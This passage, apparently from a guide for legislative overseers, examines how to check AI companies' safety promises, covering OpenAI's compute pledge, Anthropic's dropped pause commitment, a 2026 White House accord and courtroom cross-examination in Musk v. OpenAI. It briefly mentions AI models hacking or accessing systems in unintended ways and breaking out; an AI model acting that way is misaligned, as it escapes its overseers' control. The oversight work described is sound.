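A new promise shows what the leader is willing to say in public. A refusal to make one may mean that he knows of an obstacle, or only that he is following legal advice. A promise is weak evidence of what the company will do, and nobody can check it until it comes due. But whether the company kept an old promise is a question of fact, and the company usually has records that would settle it.

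Leaders who break a promise have rarely committed a crime, since they may have meant to keep it when they made it. They mostly risk embarrassment, and only if the promise was fairly specific.

### The parts of a checkable promise

A checkable promise states who is responsible, what they will do, by when, how to measure it, who will see the result, and what happens if the company breaks or revises the promise. Public pledges by AI companies usually lack several of these details.

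Each company that signed the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The table shows a rewritten version of this pledge, with invented details.

| Part | The accord | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
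| Who | The company | The head of security, by name |
| What | No "unintended" access, without saying who decides what was intended | She will count every case in which any model, released or unreleased, connects to an outside computer without written permission. |
| By when | No date | She starts on 1 January 2027, reports each case within three days of finding it, and gives a total every three months. |
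| Measured how | No measure | She uses network logs that cover every test environment, and the company keeps them for two years. |
| Shown to whom | A board committee and an outside auditor, neither of them named | An auditor named in the promise and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, see every report. The public sees the totals. |
| If broken or revised | The company fixes any issues it finds | After a missed report, the company stops testing agents with internet access until the auditor has checked the logs. It announces any change to the promise 30 days ahead, with its reasons. |

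The rewritten version no longer promises that no model will ever break out. Perhaps nobody knows how to keep that promise, and a company that has made it has a reason not to look for incidents. A company can keep a promise to count and report incidents even in a quarter when there are many.

A chief executive is unlikely to agree to all six parts on the spot, and he can reasonably say he has to ask his engineers. A committee can send him the wording before the hearing. If it hasn't, it can at least get a date for his written reply.

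### Promises in the laboratory

In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested whether promises change behaviour. In their game, player A decided whether to trust player B. If A declined, each got $5. If A trusted B, then B could either take $14 and leave A nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 unless it came up 1. When A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a 1.

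Without communication, 44% of Bs chose to roll. When B could first write A a message, many Bs promised to roll, and 67% of all Bs rolled. The share of As who trusted B rose from 56% to 74%. Each version had just over 40 pairs.

Charness and Dufwenberg think people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone who relies on them. Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) tested this against another explanation, that people simply want to keep their word. Pairs of players exchanged messages before one of them chose whether to be generous to the other. Vanberg gave some of the deciding players a new partner before they chose, without telling the partner. Many of these partners had received a promise from someone else, so they expected just as much. Roughly three quarters of the deciding players kept a promise they had made themselves. Only a little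 over half were as generous to a partner who had someone else's promise, about the same as when nobody had promised anything.

These players made a promise to one person and kept or broke it minutes later, with a few dollars at stake. A company's promise may last for years and depend on hundreds of employees, and the executive who made it may leave. If Vanberg's result carries over, a successor may not feel bound by it, so an overseer should ask the successor to make the same promise in their own name. In a later experiment, Charness and Dufwenberg found that a ready-made promise had much less effect than messages people wrote themselves. A pledge that several companies sign at a ceremony may have the same weakness.

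But companies have reasons to keep their word that the players didn't have. They want to hire researchers who care about safety, and they want legislators to believe them next time.

### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Compute means computing power, which AI researchers need for nearly every experiment.

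Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike said publicly that the company was putting products ahead of safety.

Five senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Sam Altman on 22 July 2024 (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They cited Fortune's article in a footnote, but their first question was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment. If it did, they wanted to know what steps it had taken or would take. They asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the commitment.

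OpenAI could therefore say yes and avoid giving a number. The senators had evidence that OpenAI had broken the promise, but Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company would continue to uphold it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Bloomberg's account includes no figure for what the team had received. Kwon later made commitments of his own at a hearing in Sydney.

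The promise had also changed along the way.

| Version | 20% of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | The compute it had secured by then | Controlling superintelligent AI | Four years |
| The senators' question, 22 July 2024 | Its computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon's reply, 31 July 2024 | Its computing resources | Safety-related research | "Multiple years" |
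| Altman's post on X, 1 August 2024 | Its computing resources | Safety efforts across the whole company | Not stated |

If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold after July 2023, 20% of the original amount would be 2% of the new total. Safety efforts across the whole company could also include work on ordinary products, such as filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice. The senators made this shift away from superintelligence easier by asking about AI safety in general.

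They could instead have asked how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much of it the Superalignment team used each month, and how many of the team's requests the company refused. OpenAI surely had records of all three. Nearly two years later, according to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team had received around 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware. Even then, outsiders could not prove that OpenAI had broken the promise as written, because its four-year term doesn't end until July 2027.

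The senators had more success with another promise they sought in the same letter. They asked whether OpenAI would commit to letting government agencies test its next foundation model before release. Altman replied on X that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access. The institute announced a signed agreement that August, and in December it published results from tests of OpenAI's o1 model that it and its British counterpart had run before the model's release. Because the institute itself received the promised access, it could confirm that OpenAI had provided it. Anthropic and OpenAI's 2026 pledges to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with continuing access, have the same advantage.

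### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which made conditional promises. For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would put stricter safeguards in place, and it would delay training or release if they weren't ready. Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

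Many people took this as a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. But a footnote contained an escape clause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the first version, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. A legislator who had read the footnote could have asked in 2024, "Would you pause if a competitor didn't?"

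Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. In the post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, the US government had done little about AI safety and had become more interested in competitiveness. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For security against the most capable state hackers, it cited a RAND report that called the necessary standard "currently not possible".

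In a passage of the policy quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Williams and Freund mention another problem with the old promise, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because passing one could trigger a costly pause.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a list of safeguards it would maintain regardless of what its competitors did, and recommended stronger ones for the whole industry. It also began publishing a list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

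According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund also disliked the policy change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred that it admit this openly rather than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

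The old policy does seem to have changed what Anthropic did. The company says it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to meet one of its own standards, which it put into effect in May 2025. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but outsiders can at least test whether the filters work.

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would nonetheless delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

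Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It adds that Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October about a delay of more than a month. It can also be unclear what was delayed, since The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* first says it was a model's release and later says it was the initial training. An overseer could ask for the training schedule as it stood on 1 October and the measurements that will decide whether training starts in January.

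### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with six technology executives, one each from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page document is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, while AP reports that Altman did.

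Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The commitments also have no deadlines, so a company that had done nothing by December could say it hadn't broken any of them.

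An overseer can still draw a list of questions from the accord. Which directors are on the committee? Who is the auditor, and when did the company sign the contract? Which of the four layers did the company already have on 28 September, and what has it added since? The last question prevents a company from presenting an old arrangement as a new one. The answers may also help Congress, since the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to write these measures into law.

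### Scoring the companies

Part of the answer to the question about 28 September is already public. All six signatories had published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks (Google's came from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks and those of six other companies. They gave each framework a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which were based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more reviewed the scores.

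Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table shows the accord's signatories. The governance score covers things like who makes decisions and who can challenge them. The last column covers whether the framework commits the company to an internal audit of how it manages risk, which is one part of governance.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Internal audit |
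|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 0% |

Three of the six companies that promised an internal team to check their controls had not committed to internal audit in their frameworks. This makes the accord more significant than it looks, provided the companies act on it. But those three may have had internal audits that their frameworks didn't mention.

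The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop these practices. But a company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

The study measures what companies promise rather than what they do. A company can score well for promising an outside audit and then hire a weak auditor, or not hire one at all. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its test results, although the company had committed to sharing them in its framework. Rankings also depend on what researchers count. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind in this study, but the AI Lab Watch project, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta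 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, comes closer to measuring conduct. They scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about carrying out the eight commitments that AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the commitment to protect model weights, the files that someone would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security but said little about it, which an overseer with access to the company could check.

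OpenAI ranked first in this study, even though its compute pledge remains its best-known disputed promise. Because scores like these average over many commitments, an overseer can use them to decide which companies and topics to look at, but not to determine whether a company kept a particular promise.

### When a company changes its promise

Companies have a reasonable case for revising promises, because they write safety policies for models that don't exist yet and some of their guesses turn out to be wrong. In 2024, Anthropic (2026) listed several ways in which it had fallen short of its own policy, including finishing a set of tests three days late. It said the extra time had made the tests better, and it changed the required interval from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The explanation is sensible, and few companies publish such a list, but Anthropic still relaxed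 a deadline after missing it.

A fixed promise can also do harm if circumstances change. A company that keeps running an outdated test because it promised to will spend time on the wrong danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues that fixed thresholds can put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors are less strict. But if every company may relax its safeguards when another does, standards can fall across the industry without anyone deciding to lower them.

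Some revisions come without an explanation. Stelling and colleagues compared two 2025 versions of xAI's framework. In February, xAI said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in August it said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind, in an earlier version of its framework, defined one danger threshold partly as AI that doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. In the new version, AI only had to speed up the research "substantially". Such changes make a promise harder to break, and a reader who sees only the latest version won't notice them.

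The timing of a change can also be suspicious. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, but the final version, released in August 2025, omitted them. A month earlier, the company had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking ability. xAI may have had a good reason to remove the limits, such as discovering that the tests measured danger poorly, but it didn't explain the change.

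California's SB 53 may make vague promises more attractive, because its fines apply when one of the largest developers violates its own published framework, although it isn't clear what would count as a violation. A company's lawyers can reduce the risk of a fine by replacing "will" with "may", so overseers need to keep dated copies of each version of the framework and compare them. This takes a staff member an afternoon.

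An overseer who finds a change should give the leader a chance to justify it. She can read him the old and new wording and ask who proposed the change, what they had learned since the earlier version, and who approved it. Then she can ask whether the company has since done anything the old version would have forbidden. If he answers by describing the company's plans for next year, she should repeat the question.

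## Challenging the witness: adversarial examination

Some leaders will keep talking about next year no matter how often an overseer asks about last year. Trial lawyers handle such witnesses through cross-examination, in which the lawyer states the facts and the witness mostly has to answer yes or no.

### How cross-examination works

A cross-examiner asks short leading questions. Each contains only one fact, because a witness asked about two facts at once can truthfully answer no if he disputes either. Ideally, she has a document that proves each fact and can show it to the witness if he disagrees. If he agrees, she moves on to the next fact.

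Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Ilya Sutskever this way in October 2025. Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its former chief scientist, had helped to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Before the removal, he had sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Eddy asked about a passage claiming that Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. The claim went back to a conversation between Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever said that the information came only from Murati, and that he had not spoken to Lightcap or tried to check it with him. After similar questions about other passages, Sutskever said he had learned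 "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Eddy showed that Sutskever could not vouch for parts of the memo himself, but he did not show that the memo was wrong. On one of the disputed points, Sutskever said that nothing he had learned since had changed his view.

Using a prior inconsistent statement takes more preparation. The lawyer first gets the witness to commit to his present answer, so he can't later say that she misunderstood him. She then asks questions that make the earlier statement look trustworthy before reading it out. At Calder AI, the invented company, the chief executive said publicly that the safety team could stop any test, although on 25 March he had refused the head of safety's request for a pause. Suppose committee staff have also found an email he sent the head of safety that evening.

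| Purpose | Question | Document in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Commit him to today's answer | "Your safety team can stop any test?" | His public statement of 20 April |
| | "That was also true in March?" | Calder's safety policy, in force since last year |
| | "Nobody at Calder can overrule them?" | The same policy |
| Strengthen the earlier statement | "You write your own emails to your head of safety?" | His assistant's interview |
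| | "You mean what you say in them?" | None |
| Confront him with it | "On 25 March she asked you to pause testing?" | The minutes |
| | "That evening you wrote to her, 'We can't pause. Testing goes on'?" | The email |

A lawyer in court would usually stop there, because asking "Why?" lets the witness explain. An overseer normally needs the explanation. For example, the head of safety may have withdrawn her request after a phone call, which would make the email much less damaging than it looks. The strategic use of evidence, by contrast, starts by letting witnesses give an account in their own words, which a cross-examiner tries to prevent.

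### What a court adds

Congressional committees can demand documents and take depositions too, but many hearings go ahead without either. In a large civil case, both are routine.

| | Civil trial | Congressional hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Each side can demand the other's relevant records before the trial, and a judge settles disputes. | Members have whatever the committee requested and received. |
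| Earlier sworn answers | Lawyers usually depose the main witnesses and can use the transcripts to contradict them. | Often none |
| A witness who won't answer | The judge can order him to answer on the spot. | The chair can order him to answer, but punishing a refusal takes votes and a prosecutor. |
| Unsupported accusations | The other side objects, and the judge can keep them out. | Members can say more or less what they like. |
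| The witness's side of the story | A lawyer on his own side can question him afterwards. | A friendly member may ask, if there is one. |

No judge attends a deposition, so the witness's lawyer has more room to obstruct. Steven Molo, who represented Elon Musk in a lawsuit against OpenAI, asked Sutskever what he had thought his OpenAI shares were worth when the board fired Altman. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to give a figure, and Sutskever said, "I have to obey my attorney." Federal rules allow a lawyer to give that instruction only for a few reasons, such as protecting privileged conversations, so Molo could have asked the court to order an answer.

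A judge also restrains the lawyers and corrects what they tell jurors. People watching a televised hearing get no such corrections. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. When Molo said in his closing argument that his side wasn't asking for money, she rebuked him and told the jury that Musk was seeking damages.

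### Accusation and false confessions

Many psychologists distrust adversarial questioning, largely because of its effects in police interrogations. Interrogators using the Reid technique, the most common method in American police manuals, start by assuming that the suspect is guilty. They refuse to accept denials and may exaggerate or invent evidence. They also suggest excuses or hint at leniency to make confessing seem easier.

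Catlin and colleagues' 2024 review combined 29 experiments that used mock suspects and in which the researchers knew who had done what. Most participants were American college students. The review compares accusatory methods with information-gathering interviews and with direct questioning, in which the interviewer simply asks whether the person did it.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of a confession are the number of people who confess divided by the number who don't. An odds ratio divides the odds under one method by the odds under another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

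| Comparison | Confessions | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusatory against information-gathering | False | 4.41 | 1.77 to 10.97 |
| Accusatory against information-gathering | True | 0.55 | 0.29 to 1.05 |
| Accusatory against direct questioning | False | 3.03 | 1.83 to 5.02 |
| Information-gathering against direct questioning | False | 0.69 | 0.27 to 1.78 |
| Information-gathering against direct questioning | True | 2.43 | 1.29 to 4.59 |

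If 10% of innocent people confessed in an information-gathering interview, an odds ratio of 4.41 would mean that about 33% confessed in an accusatory one, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 55%. Catlin and colleagues have moderate certainty in this result and warn that journals may have favored the more striking experiments.

For true confessions, the estimate also favours information-gathering, but the interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance. Catlin and colleagues nevertheless write in their plain-language summary that information-gathering produces more true confessions than accusation. A safer reading is that accusation makes innocent people confess more often, with no sign that it does the same for guilty people.

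The review did not test cross-examination from documents, which differs in important ways. The mock suspects had to decide whether to confess to wrongdoing, whereas a chief executive under cross-examination has to say whether he wrote the email in front of him, and a false yes would be easy to discover. The email is also real evidence rather than an interviewer's ploy. In a separate analysis of accusatory interviews that used evidence ploys, Catlin and colleagues found fewer true confessions than with information-gathering (an odds ratio of 0.37) and apparently more false ones (4.47), though they advise caution about the analysis behind the second figure.

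A senator can still slip into roughly the method the interrogators used in these experiments, by bluffing about her evidence or by continuing to insist that the witness is guilty after he has denied it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), he accused Altman and Brockman of exploiting his support for a charitable project, then turning the project into a business that made them rich. He wanted the court to remove them and award up to $134 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. OpenAI denied promising to stay a nonprofit and said that Musk, who had started his own AI company, xAI, was trying to hurt a rival. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late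 April 2026.

By then, the lawyers had a great deal of material. Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit* describes thousands of newly unsealed pages, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Murati. Musk's lawyers had also obtained hundreds of pages of Brockman's private journal. Its existence became public in January 2026, when they revealed that they had it and had questioned him about it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. In his closing argument, Molo cited a passage in which Brockman wrote that he could gain as much as $1 billion if OpenAI became a for-profit company. OpenAI said that Musk's side had cherry-picked the journal.

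Murati's evidence included a September 2022 memo in which she told Altman that "constant panic" about projects and goals was causing chaos. Jurors also watched a video of her deposition, in which a lawyer asked whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had thought Altman was honest. She answered "Not always" after a long pause, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

Other witnesses defended Altman. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after Altman's return, said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, said Altman had always seemed honest with him. Musk's side then got Achiam to say that his own stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million. That gave jurors a reason to be careful with his testimony, though it doesn't make the testimony false. A senator could likewise ask any employee what their stake in the company is worth.

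### Altman's cross-examination

Molo began his cross-examination of Altman on 12 May by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. According to KTVU, Molo then asked whether Altman had misled people he did business with, and Altman said he didn't think so. Asked whether those people would think he had, Altman said he couldn't answer for other people. Courthouse News' *Altman testifies Musk wanted control of OpenAI* reports that when Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman replied that he was sure there was some time in his life when he had not.

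These questions may have helped Molo with the jury, but they would be nearly useless to an overseer, because nobody can check whether a man is completely trustworthy. Molo got more when he asked about particular facts. GeekWire reports that Altman confirmed he owned about a third of Helion, a fusion energy company that OpenAI had dealings with. Financial disclosures in the case valued the stake at roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025. Altman said he had consistently stayed out of OpenAI's decisions about Helion, a claim that an overseer should be able to check against the minutes of those decisions.

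Molo also used a prior inconsistent statement. Altman had testified that Musk wanted to fold OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, writes that Molo accused Altman of lying because he had said in his deposition that he wasn't sure. The two statements conflict, though people sometimes remember more after reviewing old documents for a trial.

### "No equity in OpenAI"

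The trial exchange most useful to legislators concerned Altman's testimony to a Senate committee in May 2023. Senator John Kennedy had asked whether he made a lot of money, and Altman said he earned enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". Molo challenged him for not telling the senators about an indirect interest through another company, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. Altman confirmed in court that he has such an interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

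AIChief's *Sam Altman*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, gives his explanation more fully. Altman said he hadn't mentioned the interest but thought people understood what it meant to be "a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether Altman had considered Kennedy a very sophisticated investor.

Altman's 2023 answer was true if "equity" means shares he held himself, but misleading if a listener took it to mean that he had no financial interest in the company. The reports of the trial don't establish that he intended to mislead anyone. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bronston*, a perjury case based on that answer would probably fail. Kennedy hadn't asked about ownership, and he responded to the answer by joking that Altman needed a lawyer. Kennedy could have asked, "Do you have any financial interest in OpenAI, direct or indirect, including through a fund?" Molo questioned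 Altman about the omission almost exactly three years after the original answer.

### Musk's cross-examination

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, cross-examined Musk. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it said Musk had committed to giving as much as $1 billion over time, and in 2023 Musk wrote online that he had donated $100 million. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes how Savitt asked him to agree that he had not contributed a billion dollars. Musk first talked about losing trust in the team. When Savitt repeated the question, Musk said he had contributed his reputation and ideas. The judge then told him to answer, and he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

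Savitt also asked whether it was a safety risk for an AI company to operate for profit. Musk said it created "some safety risk". Savitt then asked whether xAI had that risk, and Musk said yes. If Savitt had begun with xAI, Musk would probably have defended it. But he had already made the general statement, so an exception for his own company would have looked odd.

Musk complained that the questions were "designed to trick me, essentially". That can be a fair complaint about yes-or-no questions, which can force a witness to choose between two misleading answers. But the question about the billion dollars didn't do this, since he could have said no and then explained what else he had contributed. On another occasion, Savitt reminded him of his earlier testimony that OpenAI could keep to its agreements as long as it capped investors' profits. Musk replied that it depended on how high the cap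 was, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), which was a reasonable qualification that a plain yes or no would have left out.

Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, tried to show when Musk had learned of the conduct he was complaining about, because the law gave Musk only a few years from then to sue. On 24 September 2020, Musk had written online that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." Cohen pressed him to agree that he had fully understood this at the time. The Mendocino Voice reports that Musk said he had meant it, but that Altman later reassured him.

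### What the judge kept out

Gonzalez Rogers barred OpenAI from asking whether Musk had used ketamine during his negotiations with the company. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026) reports that he had said in his deposition that he couldn't recall. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sam Altman et al. "May Not Inquire into Musk's Ketamine Use"* (2026) quotes her order, in which she accepted that a memory lapse might be relevant but noted that OpenAI had no other evidence that he took the drug. She allowed questions about his 2017 trip to the Burning Man festival because the trip might show how much attention he was paying to the negotiations.

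She also excluded the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of Altman's dismissal (Atkins, 2026, *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial*). Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reports that she quickly stopped Molo when he tried to bring up a New Yorker profile of Altman. Her rulings don't bind Congress. A senator could read the profile aloud at a hearing, and a committee could ask for WilmerHale's findings, although OpenAI might claim privilege.

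The largest topic the judge excluded was the danger of AI. An expert witness for Musk, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 1% to 3% a year over ten years. OpenAI's lawyer argued before the trial that this had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their families, according to Local News Matters. During the trial, the judge told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

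The court did admit some evidence about safety. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director who specialises in AI safety, testified that about 200 people at the company worked on safety and that he had not seen the company put profit first. But in three weeks of sworn testimony, an overseer would have learned little about whether OpenAI's tests were any good.

### A verdict about timing

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal.

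The jurors found that Musk had missed a deadline, so they didn't need to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him or whether Altman had lied to anyone. The judge had said during the trial that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", as Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports, and Molo told jurors that OpenAI could not win if they didn't believe Altman. But OpenAI won on a point that didn't depend on Altman's honesty, so his supporters can't fairly cite the verdict as proof that he told the truth. His critics still have only the testimony, much of which he disputes.

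### Useful documents and careful witnesses

Other overseers can use evidence from a lawsuit. On 8 May, during the trial, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about conflicts of interest. He cited the disclosure in court that Brockman held stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a share of Altman's family fund. He asked for a briefing, OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, and documents about the audit committee that reviews such conflicts. These requests drew on sworn evidence that Musk's lawyers had paid to obtain.

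But lawyers ask questions that help their client. Musk's side wanted jurors to distrust Altman, and OpenAI's side wanted them to see Musk as a jealous competitor. Even without the judge's instruction, neither side had much reason to ask whether a particular safety test had worked. Lawyers also pick the most damaging lines from long documents, which OpenAI complained had happened with Brockman's journal, so an overseer should read the surrounding pages before quoting such lines. The process was also slow, taking about two years from Musk's lawsuit to Altman's cross-examination.

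Adversarial examination also leads people to say and write less. The House Oversight Committee's letter cites a news report about Altman's proposal that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion. Some employees reportedly avoided an online channel set up to discuss the deal because they feared their comments might end up in court. If employees stop writing down their doubts, the next investigator will have fewer documents to find. At the trial, Altman mostly gave short, mild answers. When Molo said that other nonprofits raise billions of dollars a year, Altman replied, "I'll accept your representation," which conceded the point for the moment without confirming it.

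The danger of false confessions is much smaller for executives than for criminal suspects. A suspect may be young, exhausted and alone, and may believe that confessing will let him go home. Altman had his lawyers in the room. He could ask to see the testimony Molo was quoting, and Savitt questioned him again afterwards so he could add what the cross-examination had left out. He seems unlikely to have admitted under that pressure to something he hadn't done. With a witness like this, an overseer should worry more about getting too little information than about a false confession.

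An engineer who has never testified before and fears for her job is in a weaker position. Staff should question her in an information-gathering interview. They should save cross-examination for leaders, and use it only on the few points where they have a reliable document and have already heard the leader's account. A committee has no equivalent of Savitt to question the witness afterwards, so the chair should give the witness a few minutes at the end to explain any document that counsel put to him.

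## Judging the answers, including "I do not recall"

After the questioning, staff have to decide which answers to believe. Experiments suggest that people who judge by a witness's manner, such as whether he hesitated, fidgeted or looked away, do only slightly better than chance.

### Why manner is a poor guide

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined experiments in which nearly 25,000 people, without special training or equipment, judged whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to believe each other. Police officers and other professionals did no better than students.

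Nervousness is a misleading sign of lying because honest people get nervous too. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers who badly wanted to be believed looked more deceptive, whether or not they were lying. A chief executive whose job may depend on a hearing could easily look deceptive while telling the truth. People also told lies from truth more accurately when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see him, so a staff member who works from a transcript probably loses little by not seeing the executive's face.

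Interviewers can judge answers somewhat better by making it harder to lie. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2015), in *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, reviewed three ways to do this: adding to the speaker's mental effort, for example by asking for the story in reverse order; encouraging him to say more; and asking questions he didn't expect. Overall accuracy was 71% with these techniques and 56% with standard interviews. Judges recognised 67% of lies instead of 47%, and 67% of truths instead of 57%.

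An overall figure can't normally be higher than both of its parts, so the 71% presumably comes from a somewhat different set of results, and 67% is the safer number. Only 14 of the studies compared the two approaches directly. Timothy Levine and two colleagues disputed the size of the gain in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach to lie detection* (2018). Vrij, Fisher and Blank replied with a new analysis that they said supported their main results. A committee can easily ask for more detail or raise an unexpected topic, but it should probably not ask a chief executive to recount a board meeting in reverse order.

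### Ten false answers in a hundred

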